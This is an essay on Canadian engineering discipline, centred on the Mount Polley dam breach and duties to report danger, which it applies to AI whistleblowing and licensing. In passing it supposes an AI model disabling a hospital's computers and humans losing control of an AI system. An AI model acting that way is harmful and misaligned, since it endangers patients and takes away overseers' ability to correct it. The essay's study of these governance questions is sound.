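The mine's owner, Mount Polley Mining Corporation, built a low dam in 1996 and kept raising it as the waste accumulated. By 2014 it was about 42 metres higher. The engineering firm Knight Piésold was responsible for the design until early 2011, when another firm, AMEC, took over.

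After the collapse, the province and two First Nations appointed three independent engineers, the Mount Polley Review Panel, to find the cause. Their *Report on Mount Polley Tailings Storage Facility Breach* (2015), delivered in less than six months, found no evidence that human interference, water flowing over the top or erosion inside the dam had caused the failure. The remains of the dam had moved outward and rotated, which suggested that the ground underneath had given way.

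The reviewers drilled into that ground and found a continuous layer of fine soil that had settled on the bed of a glacial lake. Heavy loads in the distant past had compressed and strengthened it, but the growing dam eventually weighed more than those loads, and the soil began to compress again. When soil compresses faster than water can drain from it, the water pressure rises and the soil loses strength. Laboratory tests and computer models confirmed that the layer could have failed under the dam's weight.

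The review panel mainly blamed the design, because earlier site investigations had missed the layer and the designers had not recognised the danger. The steepness of the dam's outer face triggered the failure. The face extended 1.3 metres outward for every metre of height, a slope of about 38 degrees. The original design had proposed 2 metres, or about 27 degrees, which the panel concluded would have prevented the failure. The panel also found that the dam had collapsed without warning and that government inspections would not have prevented the collapse.

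### Todd Martin

Todd Martin was AMEC's senior engineer for soils and foundations at Mount Polley from March 2011 to December 2012. Colleagues considered him a leading designer of tailings dams. Engineers and Geoscientists BC (2018) accused him of negligence or unprofessional conduct. He settled in February 2022, after mediation by a former Supreme Court of Canada judge, and admitted only some of the allegations.

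Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Consent Order* (2022) lists five failings:

- Martin had extra holes drilled beside the dam in 2011, about half a kilometre apart, but did not recommend drilling through the dam into the soil directly beneath it.
- He kept no record of field observations that had helped persuade him that the soil under the dam differed from the weak soil in an older borehole nearby.
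- He and other senior engineers visited too rarely. Martin went once in 2011 and not at all in 2012.
- Only one working instrument measured water pressure in the soil under the dam itself.
- He did not sufficiently warn the mining company that it was departing from the design, for example by leaving some of the rock on the outer slope uncompacted.

The order calls only the missing record "unprofessional conduct". It describes the other four failings as inconsistent with prudent engineering practice.

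The missing drill holes are closely related to the cause that the review panel had identified seven years earlier. But the regulator did not allege that the conduct of Martin or the other two engineers had caused or contributed to the collapse, and it made no finding about why the dam failed.

### Stephen Rice

Martin left for a rival firm, BGC, at the end of 2012, and other engineers on the project left around the same time. Stephen Rice, AMEC's regional manager, became the most senior engineer on the job and had to put together a new team. He named Laura Fidel, who had been a licensed engineer for about two years, as engineer of record and project manager, and assigned himself to check the next stage of the design.

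Rice at first contested the charges. After a disciplinary panel ruled that the regulator could cross-examine him, he stopped disputing them but did not admit that they were true. He said he was relying on the regulator's decision not to blame him for the collapse. The hearing took two days instead of two weeks.

Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Determination of the Discipline Committee* (2020) found all the allegations proved. Rice had spent most of his recent career in management and had no specialised training in soils and foundations. When an investigator asked whether he could have challenged Martin's thinking on the design, he replied: "No, I had every confidence in Todd and still do." He did not find out what soils lay under the dam or question its steep slope. The regulator's expert knew of no comparable tailings dam that high with such a steep face. Rice kept no record of his review,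 and his time sheets for early 2013 show only four hours on the project.

He never visited the dam. When Fidel went on maternity leave in February 2014, he did not appoint another engineer of record. Water spilled over the dam in May 2014, and AMEC learned that the level was close to the top only when the mine reported the spill. When the dam collapsed ten weeks later, AMEC still had no engineer of record for it.

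The panel applied a demanding test for unprofessional conduct, which required a "marked departure" from the standard expected of a competent engineer. A minor or inadvertent lapse would not count. Negligence was a separate and less serious finding. The panel said that a regulator can find an engineer negligent without showing that anyone suffered harm, so in principle it could have disciplined Rice for the same review even if the dam had not failed.

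### Laura Fidel

Fidel contested everything. Her hearing took twelve days in the summer and autumn of 2020, and the panel issued its decision the following July. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Determination of the Discipline Committee* (2021) found five allegations proved and dismissed six. (It also considered alleged breaches of the code of ethics, which covered the same conduct.)

| Allegation against Fidel | Result |
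|---|---|
| Became engineer of record without enough training or experience | Dismissed |
| Took responsibility for the construction monitoring manual without being qualified | Dismissed |
| Sealed the manual and design drawings, though another engineer was mainly responsible for the design | Proved |
| Visited the dam only once in thirteen months | Proved |
| Did not make sure that suitably experienced engineers inspected it | Proved |
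| Did not get regular updates on the water level | Dismissed |
| Did not have the effects of changes in the water level assessed | Dismissed |
| Did not warn the mining company against using students as inspectors | Dismissed |
| Did not ask for and review reports on water seeping through the dam | Proved |
| Fell short in a report on the previous stage of construction | Dismissed |
| Did not have an unfilled excavation at the foot of the dam assessed | Proved |

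Several of these failures began with other people's decisions. AMEC had budgeted for Fidel to visit only once during construction, as it had for Martin the year before. The mining company had hired undergraduate engineering students to do most of the monitoring, an arrangement Fidel inherited. It also regularly updated Martin's new firm on the water level but kept AMEC less well informed. The panel wrote that Fidel had been "severely let down by her senior colleagues".

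It still held Fidel responsible for not doing more. The budget had money for her to visit the site again, because Rice had not used the 40 hours set aside for his own visit. She could also have refused to seal the design until she had reviewed it thoroughly, as the regulator's published guidelines required.

Four of the five proven allegations concerned monitoring. Better monitoring might not have saved the dam, because the review panel found no warning signs before the collapse. An experienced visitor might have questioned the steep slope, but the disciplinary panel did not have to decide whether questioning it would have made a difference.

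### Two panels disagree about the same appointment

The panel in Rice's disciplinary case found that Fidel did not have enough experience to be engineer of record at Mount Polley, and that appointing her was unprofessional conduct. Ten months later, the panel in Fidel's own case decided that the regulator had not proved she was unqualified.

The two panels heard different evidence. In both cases the regulator relied on Andrew Robertson, an expert on tailings dams, who said an engineer of record for such a complex dam typically needs at least twenty years' experience. Rice did not challenge him, and Fidel did not give evidence at Rice's hearing. At her own hearing, Fidel called another expert, who said she was qualified for the more limited role that AMEC and the mining company had given her. Both experts agreed that no industry publication had defined the duties of an engineer of record at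 the time. Her panel refused to discipline her under an unwritten standard on which experts disagreed. One of its three members thought she had breached the code of ethics by accepting the job, but agreed that this was not unprofessional conduct.

The decision seems fair to Fidel, but it weakened the lesson for other junior engineers. Refusing the appointment would have been her best chance to protect the public, and the panel did not find that she had to.

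A frontier AI company could easily end up in a similar position. Suppose its senior safety researchers leave for a competitor and an executive asks a junior colleague to sign the next risk report. The colleague may be flattered, and nobody has written down how much experience the job requires. A regulator that charged the colleague with accepting work beyond their ability might lose for the same reason. It would probably do better with a charge based on a clear rule it had already published, like the charge about the seal.

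### The penalties

By law, no fine could exceed $25,000. The outcomes below come from Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Mount Polley Investigation Concludes; Three Engineers Disciplined*.

| | Fine | Legal costs | Other penalties | Status when the case ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd Martin | $25,000 | $69,000 | Conditions if he applies for a new licence | Retired |
| Stephen Rice | $25,000 | $107,500 | Two-year suspension and supervision if he returns | Retired |
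| Laura Fidel | None | None | Two-month suspension and three courses | Still practising |

Martin and Rice had given up their licences before their cases ended, so the threat of a suspension would matter only if they wanted to return. Fidel, the most junior of the three, was the only one whose work the regulator interrupted. But Martin and Rice paid far more money, and the panels treated Rice's misconduct as much more serious than Fidel's. His penalty panel placed it at "the serious end of the scale", according to *Engineers disciplined 7 years after Mount Polley mine disaster in British Columbia*.

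The regulator had asked for a four-month suspension for Fidel. In Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Decision and Order of the Discipline Committee on Penalty and Costs* (2022), the panel chose two months because she was inexperienced at the time, had a clean record and had learned from what happened. It saw no need to deter her personally but wanted to send a strong message to other engineers. It also accepted that she had suffered from years of news coverage, some of which unfairly linked her conduct to the collapse. It criticised the regulator for showing little concern about this.

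Publicity may therefore have hurt Fidel more than the formal penalty did. Publicity is a poor punishment because journalists and the public may not distinguish between an engineer who caused a disaster and one who made too few site visits.

The regulator did not discipline AMEC or the mining company, because it had no power over firms at the time. The people who set the budget for site visits faced no professional penalty for it, except Rice, to the extent that he helped set it.

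### What changed in British Columbia

After the collapse, the regulator published guidelines on investigating the ground under dams, ran seminars, and updated its guidelines to explain the duties of an engineer of record. An engineer in Fidel's position would now find it harder to argue that those duties were undefined.

A new law, the Professional Governance Act, replaced the old one in February 2021. It raised the maximum fine for an individual to $100,000, twenty times Ontario's maximum, and allowed fines of up to $250,000 for a firm. It also let the regulator oversee and audit engineering firms. The higher fines did not apply to the Mount Polley cases because the engineers had done the work under the old law. Even a $100,000 fine might not deter an AI engineer who owns shares worth millions.

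The provincial government moved faster. It promised to act immediately on seven of the review panel's recommendations and to review the mining code, according to Mining Weekly's *Flawed design fingered in Mt Polley tailings dam failure*. Within days it was introducing new requirements for tailings pond operators, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Mount Polley mine disaster report prompts tighter rules in B.C* (2015). The province's chief inspector of mines investigated separately and made another 19 recommendations, listed in the Government of British Columbia's *Chief Inspector of Mines' Investigation Report on Mount Polley*.

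The mine is still operating. In July 2026 two ministers approved plans to raise the dam by another 13 metres, to 77 metres, so that production can continue until 2033, according to The Canadian Press (2026).

### The Algo Centre Mall

On 23 June 2012, part of a rooftop car park fell into the Algo Centre Mall in Elliot Lake, Ontario, and killed two women. The roof had leaked since the mall opened in 1980, and water and road salt rusted the steel until a connection between a beam and a column failed.

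A public inquiry under Paul Bélanger, a retired judge, reported in October 2014 that the human failures were at least as serious as the failure of the steel. Successive owners had patched the leaks instead of paying for effective waterproofing, and engineers who visited over the years had not stopped the decay.

The last inspection took place about ten weeks before the collapse. The inspector saw rust but reported that the building was structurally sound. He told the inquiry that he later removed a photograph and a reference to continuing leaks from the report at the owner's request. Another engineer had already signed it.

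PEO, Ontario's engineering regulator, had disciplined the inspector over other projects before the collapse, and he no longer had the right to practise when he examined the mall. PEO had therefore identified a risky engineer in time, but he still examined the building. He could do so because a licence holder can take responsibility for an unlicensed person's work, which left the public depending on the colleague who signed for his.

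Prosecutors charged the inspector with criminal negligence, and a judge acquitted him in June 2017. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt of a "marked and substantial" departure from reasonable conduct. A disciplinary panel can act on weaker evidence of a less serious failure, which is one advantage of having a professional regulator as well as criminal law.

The reforms were slow and incomplete. Ontario's 2017 amendments addressed only "a few" of the inquiry's recommendations to change the licensing system, according to the Ontario Society of Professional Engineers' *Recommended Changes to the Professional Engineers Act* (2021). The amendments led to the fuller public register and to PEO's power to warn others about a danger. The inquiry had also called for compulsory continuing education, but seven years later PEO was still the only engineering regulator in Canada that didn't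 require it. PEO has since introduced the requirement.

### The Toronto stage collapse

A week before the mall collapsed, a temporary stage roof fell in Toronto's Downsview Park before a Radiohead concert and killed Scott Johnson, the band's drum technician. The province charged the concert promoter, a staging company and an engineer with safety offences, but a judge stayed the charges in 2017 because the case had taken too long. In 2020 the engineer, who had retired, admitted professional misconduct to a PEO panel.

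By October 2021, the Professional Engineers Act did not reflect any of the recommendations a coroner's inquest had made in 2019, according to the Ontario Society of Professional Engineers. The society complained that internal committees at the regulator, Professional Engineers Ontario (PEO), resisted change, and it wanted the attorney general to be able to order PEO to amend its regulations. The society represents engineers, and some of the reforms it sought would reduce their paperwork, but the delays it describes are hard to defend after a death.

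### Who found the cause, and who paid

In British Columbia, independent experts explained the collapse in less than six months, while the regulator took about six years to issue its first disciplinary decision. At Elliot Lake, a public inquiry rather than PEO showed how the owners' decisions and the engineers' failures had combined. These investigators could look at everyone involved, but a disciplinary panel considers only the charges against one engineer, who has a right to answer them and may have a career at stake.

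A regulator has good reasons to avoid arguing about the cause of a disaster. At Mount Polley, it would have had to show how each person's choices affected a dam that several firms had designed over eighteen years. Leaving out the cause simplified the cases and led Rice not to contest his. But the public learned less about whether the misconduct had contributed to the breach, and the engineers found it easier to argue for lighter penalties. Fidel's panel called it "critically important" that nobody had linked her conduct to the breach.

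Regulators punish senior staff as well as junior staff after a disaster. Martin and Rice were both senior, and Rice was a manager. But two of the three Mount Polley engineers had retired by the time they were penalised, as had the engineer in the Toronto case. When a regulator takes six or eight years to act, the most experienced people have often left the profession. Owners who cut costs or press for a favourable report usually don't hold an engineering licence.

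### The defence of the system

Defenders of professional discipline can point out that an inquiry usually ends after it makes its recommendations, while a regulator can write them into guidelines and enforce them for decades. The disciplinary hearings also revealed details other engineers can learn from, such as a budget that covered one site visit and a reviewer who trusted a famous colleague too much. Fidel's colleagues wrote that she had shared her experience within the firm to help others improve.

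However, most of the improvements in British Columbia did not depend on punishing anyone. The regulator described the duties of an engineer of record in a 2016 guideline, four years before it issued its first decision against the Mount Polley engineers. The collapse and the experts' report had already shown why it was needed. Discipline may have made engineers take the guideline more seriously, but the cases provide no direct evidence of this.

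Defenders of licensing can also point out that most dams and buildings stand, and that disasters attract attention because they are rare. But this doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to licensing rather than to building codes, government approvals or the owners' fear of losing money. The Mount Polley reviewers were also dissatisfied with the existing record, estimating that British Columbia would have about two tailings dam failures every ten years if nothing changed. They recommended both better engineering practice and safer technology, such as removing water from tailings before storing them, which reduces the damage if a dam's engineers make a mistake.

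### Disasters that nobody can investigate afterwards

Some AI accidents would suit this kind of process. If a model disabled a hospital's computers for a week, investigators could examine the records, experts could establish what went wrong, and a regulator could discipline an engineer who had signed a careless test report. If the case took as long as the Mount Polley case and ended in December 2026, it would concern a decision from the spring of 2019, when OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages. The resulting guidance might be badly out of date, but people would have survived the accident and could still use it.

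The worst outcomes people fear from frontier AI differ from past engineering disasters. A pandemic that began with a model's instructions could kill millions before anyone finished investigating, and humans who had lost control of an AI system might be unable to hold a hearing. A penalty years later can't compensate anyone for such a disaster. It also gives engineers little extra reason for caution, since even one who expected to survive would have far more to fear from the disaster itself than from a fine or suspension.

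The rule that negligence does not require harm is therefore the most useful part of the Mount Polley decisions for AI. A regulator could discipline an engineer for approving a model after a superficial review, even if nothing went wrong. But Rice did his superficial review in 2013, while the dam was still standing, and the regulator opened its investigations only after it failed. To help prevent a catastrophe caused by an AI model, a regulator would have to learn about the bad review before the model's release.

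## The duty to report danger, and protection for those who do

A regulator can rarely learn about a dangerous decision in time unless someone who knows about it speaks up. Canadian engineers have a duty to report dangers to the public, either to the regulator or to another responsible party. In Quebec and Ontario, an engineer can often meet this duty without telling the regulator. British Columbia has a stronger duty and punishes employers who retaliate, but the duty applies only when the person creating the danger is also licensed.

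### The duty in three provinces

Under article 2.03 of Quebec's code of ethics, an engineer who "considers that certain works are a danger to public safety" must notify the regulator or "the persons responsible for such work", according to the OIQ. An engineer who tells a site manager about a cracked beam has therefore complied, even if the manager does nothing.

The article does not mention confidentiality. A separate Quebec law lets professionals reveal a secret if they reasonably believe there is a serious risk of death or serious injury to an identified person or group, as the OIQ explains in its notes on the draft code. This exception would cover an engineer who knows which families live under a failing balcony. It less clearly covers an AI engineer who fears a pandemic, because nobody could identify the victims in advance.

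The Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec's draft *Code de déontologie des ingénieurs* would remove the regulator from the list of those to notify about dangerous works. Engineers would instead tell the person in charge, the owner or "the competent authority". They would also have to report colleagues whose conduct casts doubt on their integrity or competence, and could not encourage others to keep quiet about them.

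In Ontario, an engineer commits misconduct by failing to "correct or report" a situation that the engineer believes may endanger the public. PEO's rule does not specify who must receive the report, and an engineer who fixes the problem need not report it. The rule does not mention confidentiality or reprisals. Because PEO cannot discipline anyone solely for breaking the code of ethics, an engineer who revealed an employer's secret to prevent a collapse would probably not be disciplined by PEO, but could still be sued or dismissed.

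Section 58 of British Columbia's *Professional Governance Act* is much more specific. It requires an engineer to "promptly" report another licence holder whose work may pose a risk of significant harm to people or the environment. The report goes to the registrar of that person's regulator, who must treat it as a complaint. According to Engineers Canada's *Guideline on the duty to report* (2024), no other Canadian engineering regulator had a legislated duty of this kind.

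| | Quebec | Ontario | British Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the engineer must report | Works that endanger public safety | A situation that may endanger the public | A licence holder's work that may pose a risk of significant harm |
| Who must be told | The OIQ or those responsible for the works | Not specified | The registrar of that person's regulator |
| How certain the engineer must be | The engineer "considers" the works dangerous | The engineer "believes" there may be danger | Reasonable and probable grounds |
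| Confidential information | Not mentioned in article 2.03 | Not mentioned | Must be reported, even if another Act prohibits disclosure |
| Protection from reprisal | None in article 2.03 | None in the misconduct rule | Reprisals are an offence |

### How British Columbia's duty works

British Columbia created the duty after a 2018 review of its reliance on professionals in forestry, mining and other resource industries. According to the Office of the Superintendent of Professional Governance's *Duty to Report* (2024), professionals had been reluctant to report their peers, feared reprisals and doubted that a regulator would act. The office oversees the province's engineering regulator and several others.

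An engineer needs objective and credible information before reporting a danger, but doesn't have to prove the case. The Office of the Superintendent of Professional Governance's *OSPG Guidance for Registrants and Employers or Partners of Registrants* (2022) gives examples of conduct that should generally trigger a report, including a colleague's refusal to correct a serious technical error, and the removal of a consultant's signed report or tampering with documents. An AI engineer who deleted a failed test from an evaluator's report would fit the example of tampering.

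A company must also report an engineer in writing if it dismisses the engineer because of such a danger, or would have done so had the engineer not resigned first. This prevents the company from letting a dangerous engineer move to a competitor without warning anyone.

The Act forbids anyone to dismiss, suspend, intimidate or financially penalise an engineer for making a report. An individual who breaks this rule, or who fails to make a required report, faces a fine of up to $200,000, up to two years in prison, or both. A firm faces a fine of up to $500,000. Where possible, the regulator names itself as the complainant to protect the person who made the report, though the evidence may still make that person's identity obvious.

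However, section 58 does not apply if the person responsible for the danger has no licence. If a licensed engineer warns an unlicensed chief executive that a model could help someone make a virus, and the executive releases it anyway, section 58 would not require the engineer to report the executive. The province's code of ethics must include a broader duty that covers employers. But the Act's ban on reprisals refers to section 58 and to complaints about licence holders, so it may not protect an engineer who reports an unlicensed executive. A firm permit would close part of this gap, because a registered firm counts as a licence holder.

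The duty also covers bad practice rather than dangerous industries. Engineers Canada gives the example of a nuclear engineer who meets professional standards and keeps the risk within accepted limits. The regulator would probably take no action, and it does not want reports made only because someone opposes nuclear power. Under this approach, an AI engineer who thinks nobody should build more capable models would have nothing to report. The engineer would need to show that someone had fallen below a standard, which is difficult where few standards exist.

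### Why so few engineers are punished for silence

Mackenzie and colleagues found only one breach of article 2.03 among 668 findings against Quebec engineers from 2010 to 2024. It came in the last five years of that period.

One possible explanation is that nearly everyone complies. Article 2.03 is easy to follow, since engineers need only talk to the person responsible. Quebec's engineers also report one another.

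But silence is also very hard to detect. An engineer who notices a danger and says nothing leaves no document, and may be the only person who knows. If the structure later fails, the prosecutor has to show that the engineer considered it dangerous at the time. An engineer who thought it was safe may have broken the rules on competence, but has not broken article 2.03. Prosecutors therefore have good reason to charge the bad inspection instead of the silence that followed it.

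The regulator may also not be looking for this offence. To find unreported dangers, Quebec's inspectors would have to ask engineers which warnings they had considered giving and compare their answers with what happened on each project.

A survey suggests that engineers often see their profession's advice ignored. In October 2025, the Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec (2026) surveyed 2,368 of its members and candidates for the profession online. Of the engineers who worked in the public sector, 55 per cent had at some point seen recommended infrastructure maintenance passed over in favour of another project.

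The 55 per cent did not necessarily see a danger and keep quiet. The published figure does not show how many engineers warned anyone. Some of the maintenance was probably not urgent, and a government with a limited budget may have had good reasons to fix something else first. The figure also covers whole careers, and several engineers may have had the same bridge in mind. People frustrated about maintenance may have been more likely to answer, and the regulator used the result to promote its proposals for managing public infrastructure.

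Still, if even a small share of these cases involved a real danger, engineers must have had to choose between speaking and staying silent far more often than the disciplinary record suggests. The best explanation for the single finding is that the duty is easy to satisfy and a breach is hard to prove, so the finding is a poor measure of how many engineers stay silent.

### An engineer who did report

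Evan Vokes, an engineer at the pipeline company TransCanada in Calgary, told his managers that the company was breaking rules on welding and inspection. Their response did not satisfy him, so in 2012 he complained to the National Energy Board, which then regulated pipelines crossing provincial borders. TransCanada dismissed him the same year.

In October 2012, CBC News reported his story. The board said TransCanada's own audit had confirmed many of his allegations, and it announced a wider audit of the company. The board did not think the problems posed an immediate danger, and TransCanada said it had been correcting them.

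Vokes was right about much of what he reported, but he still lost his job. His report worked because he took it to a body with power over the pipelines. An engineering regulator could have investigated individual engineers, but it could not have ordered a pipeline company to change its inspections.

British Columbia's present law might not have protected Vokes even if he had worked there. It bans reprisals for reports and complaints to professional regulators, but he went to the regulator of his industry. An AI engineer could face the same problem after reporting a dangerous model to a government testing institute. A law for AI engineers would need to protect reports to any public body that can act on them.

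### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed. Employees who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

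Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise. But a threat can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out, and an employee who has signed such an agreement cannot easily tell others about it.

Engineers Canada advises engineers to avoid legal arrangements that compromise their obligation to report. A licensed engineer at OpenAI could have cited this advice when refusing to sign the departure agreement, but it would not have protected their shares. In British Columbia, cancelling an engineer's shares because of a section 58 report would probably be an illegal financial penalty. An agreement that every departing employee must sign is a harder case, because the company is punishing people for refusing to sign, not for making a report.

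In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that bar criticism of the company over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks were not yet regulated.

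The following month, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company had discouraged staff from going to federal authorities and made them waive whistleblower rewards. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The whistleblowers had to use an investor-protection law that covers AI safety only indirectly.

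### Whistleblower laws for AI staff

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, addresses the problem the letter described. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to disclose evidence about their own safety practices and on public bodies to check it. The law's whistleblower rules give the state another source of evidence when a company's account is incomplete.

Under SB 53, a frontier AI company may not punish a protected employee for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but does not have to show that the company broke any law. The act also protects reports that the company has violated SB 53. The company may not use a contract to prevent either kind of report, so an agreement like OpenAI's could not lawfully stop one.

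An employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

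That last rule could matter a great deal, because employers and employees often disagree about the reason for a dismissal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, said that the company dismissed him in 2024 partly because he had sent the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his departure. Outsiders can't easily settle such a dispute without strong evidence from inside the company.

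SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. An evaluator would normally qualify, but a pretraining engineer who came across the same evidence might not, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The danger must also amount to a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

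U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would protect reports of security weaknesses and of failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, and it does not limit protection to safety staff. An employee punished for reporting could seek reinstatement and back pay.

The European Union protects a wider group. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and lets them go to the authorities without first telling their employer. Under the timetable in the EU's AI Act, this protection extends to reports of breaches of that Act from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. But the directive protects people who report breaches of law, so a report of dangerous conduct is protected only if the AI Act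 prohibits that conduct.

It is hard to tell how often employees of AI companies use these channels. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish an anonymised summary of the reports each year, starting in 2027. Even then, a low number of reports could mean that the companies are safe, that staff are afraid to report, or that managers solve problems when staff first raise them.

### A right to speak and a duty to speak

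SB 53 and the European directive give people a right to report danger but don't require them to, whereas a duty makes silence an offence. A duty works best alongside protection, because without it engineers must risk either their licence by staying silent or their job by reporting.

A duty to report can help an engineer who already wants to report a colleague but might seem disloyal for doing so, because the engineer can say that the law left no choice. Managers might also handle a warning more carefully if they knew that the engineer would have to take it further. Engineers Canada recommends that engineers whose advice is overruled first explain the danger to their employer, then go to the client, and finally report to the regulator or another authority. Under a similar rule, an AI company would know from the start that a dispute could reach an outside authority.

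The threat of punishment is probably less important. Suppose an engineer believes that reporting a dangerous model carries a 10 per cent chance of losing shares worth $1 million, an expected cost of $100,000. If the maximum fine for silence is $200,000 and the chance of conviction is 1 per cent, the expected cost of silence is only $2,000. The chance of conviction would have to be 50 per cent for the two to match. Prison and the loss of a licence would strengthen the deterrent, but judging by Quebec's record, even 1 per cent may be too high. A duty would therefore have to work mainly through conscience and professional custom.

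A duty to report can also give engineers a reason not to look for danger. In Quebec and Ontario, the duty begins only when the engineer believes something is dangerous, so an evaluator who expects a bad result could avoid the duty by not running the test. British Columbia's requirement of reasonable and probable grounds makes it harder for engineers to ignore evidence they already have, but doesn't force them to collect more. That would require rules about which tests to run.

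### Would a licence help?

SB 53 protects AI staff without licensing anyone, so supporters of licensing have to show that a licence would add something. It could, for example, support engineers who refuse to take part. Whistleblower laws usually protect people who pass on information, but an engineer may also need to refuse to sign a report. A licensed engineer could point to a professional rule as the reason for refusing.

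A licence would also connect AI engineers with a regulator outside their company. They could ask it for advice before deciding whether to report, and it could investigate without revealing who had come forward. Canadian engineers also have insurance through Engineers Canada that covers some of the costs of whistleblowing, including legal fees, lost employment and finding new work. Such insurance might not replace an AI engineer's shares, but it could pay for a lawyer.

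On the other hand, a licence is something else engineers could lose by reporting danger. An engineer who knows that a safety report left out a failed test may have helped to write it, and reporting the omission would then mean admitting their own part to the body that can end their career. British Columbia's regulator can require licence holders to answer questions and hand over records, and the ban on reprisals does not guarantee them immunity from discipline.

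The problem gets worse with time because British Columbia requires a prompt report. An engineer who comes forward after three months also reveals a second offence, the delay itself. An unlicensed employee in California who waited three months would not have broken any duty under SB 53. A regulator for AI engineers could reduce this problem by promising lighter penalties to people who report their own mistakes, even late, as long as they do so before anyone is hurt.

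A more serious objection is that an engineering regulator might not understand the report or be able to store it safely. Engineers Canada recommends that engineers attach copies of all the documents that support their allegation. These might be photographs and calculations for a building, but for an AI model that can help design a virus, they might include the model's instructions for doing so, which a small regulator should not keep in an ordinary complaint file. Some evidence may also be classified, so the regulator's staff would need security clearance to read it.

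Supporters can reply that the regulator could hire experts despite competition from AI companies, and that it could pass urgent reports to someone else instead of judging every one itself. In British Columbia, public bodies must disclose information about a risk of significant harm "without delay", and this duty overrides their usual confidentiality rules. *Disclosure by public bodies of risks to public health or safety* (2016), by the law firm Ng Ariss Fong, describes this duty and a 2015 court case about how it applied to the province's engineering regulator. A regulator for AI engineers could have a similar duty to alert a government office that has the expertise to assess a model and the power to stop its release.

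If such an office existed, engineers might do better to warn it directly and tell the regulator afterwards. Quebec's draft code would similarly have engineers report dangerous works to the competent authority instead of the OIQ. An engineer can usually find out which authority is responsible for a bridge, but before engineers could report a frontier model this way, a government would have to decide who has the power to act on the warning.

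## Managers and companies

An engineer may believe that an AI model needs two more months of testing, but a manager decides whether to pay for them. Some managers are licensed engineers, and their regulator can discipline them for decisions about money and schedules. It cannot discipline a chief executive who has no licence. Canadian provinces partly address this by licensing companies as well as people, and three American states have passed laws that put safety duties on AI companies.

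### When managing counts as engineering

During the Covid-19 pandemic, several senior engineers at Alberta school boards decided not to install HEPA filters, which remove fine particles from the air. People complained to APEGA, Alberta's engineering regulator, alleging both unskilled practice and unprofessional conduct. The engineers replied that the filters would not prevent infections and would cost far too much. They held leadership jobs and did no technical work themselves, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *Once an engineer, always an engineer* (2025), which describes two of the resulting appeals.

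APEGA's Investigative Committee dismissed the complaints for lack of evidence. Its decisions had described the engineers as leaders and managers, so the complainants argued on appeal that it had not held them to an engineer's standards. APEGA's Appeal Board disagreed, finding that the committee had mentioned their jobs only as context. Professional standards applied because the engineers used the title P.Eng. and their decisions met the legal definition of engineering. The committee had applied those standards and found the engineers' decisions reasonable, and the board dismissed both appeals.

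According to APEGA, the Appeal Board considers only whether a committee's decision was reasonable, and either upholds the decision or sends the case to a disciplinary hearing. So these rulings don't settle whether the schools needed filters.

By the same reasoning, a licensed head of safety at an AI company who cut testing from eight weeks to two could not claim that she had only managed the schedule. But the Alberta engineers won even though they had relied partly on cost. A manager who weighs a danger against the expense and reaches a defensible conclusion will probably keep her licence. Experts disagree about how much testing AI needs, so a wide range of conclusions may be defensible.

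### Managers without a licence

An engineering regulator cannot discipline an executive who has no licence, though it could ask a court to fine the executive for unlicensed practice. Ontario's definition of engineering includes "managing", so an unlicensed executive who directs technical work might be practising illegally unless a licensed engineer takes responsibility for the work, as happens in most companies. Choosing a launch date or freezing hiring is probably not engineering, and the regulator could not hold a hearing on whether an unlicensed executive's schedule was reckless.

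A licensing law that ignored this problem would give AI companies a reason to leave the final decision on each release to someone who had never been an engineer. If a legislature instead required whoever approves a release to hold a licence, it would have to either bar many chief executives from their companies' most important decision or create a licence that did not require the ability to judge the technical evidence.

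### Permits for companies

A firm permit makes the company itself answerable to the engineering regulator. Ontario requires one only from companies that offer engineering services to the public. A company that sells access to an AI model could argue that it sells a product rather than a service and so needs no permit. Alberta and British Columbia generally also require permits from companies that do engineering for their own use, a rule that would fit AI companies better.

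All three provinces require the company to name at least one licensed engineer who takes responsibility for its engineering. Ontario also expects it to carry liability insurance or tell its clients that it has none. In Alberta and British Columbia, the company must also write a practice management plan that explains how it assigns work to competent people, checks the results and keeps records. In British Columbia the plan covers ethics, quality management and continuing education. Companies there must also arrange an independent review of high-risk work and name a "responsible officer" from senior management, who need not be an engineer.

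British Columbia's auditors check whether a company has the required plan and follows it. Alberta has a Practice Review Board that can examine how a company practises. Ontario has relied mainly on complaints.

Maximum fines vary widely by province. British Columbia can fine a firm up to $250,000. Ontario's limit of $5,000 applies to companies as well as individuals, and Alberta's has been $10,000. Losing its permit would hurt a large company far more than any of these fines, because it could no longer lawfully do engineering in the province. A regulator might hesitate to impose that penalty, since it would also stop the company's safe projects.

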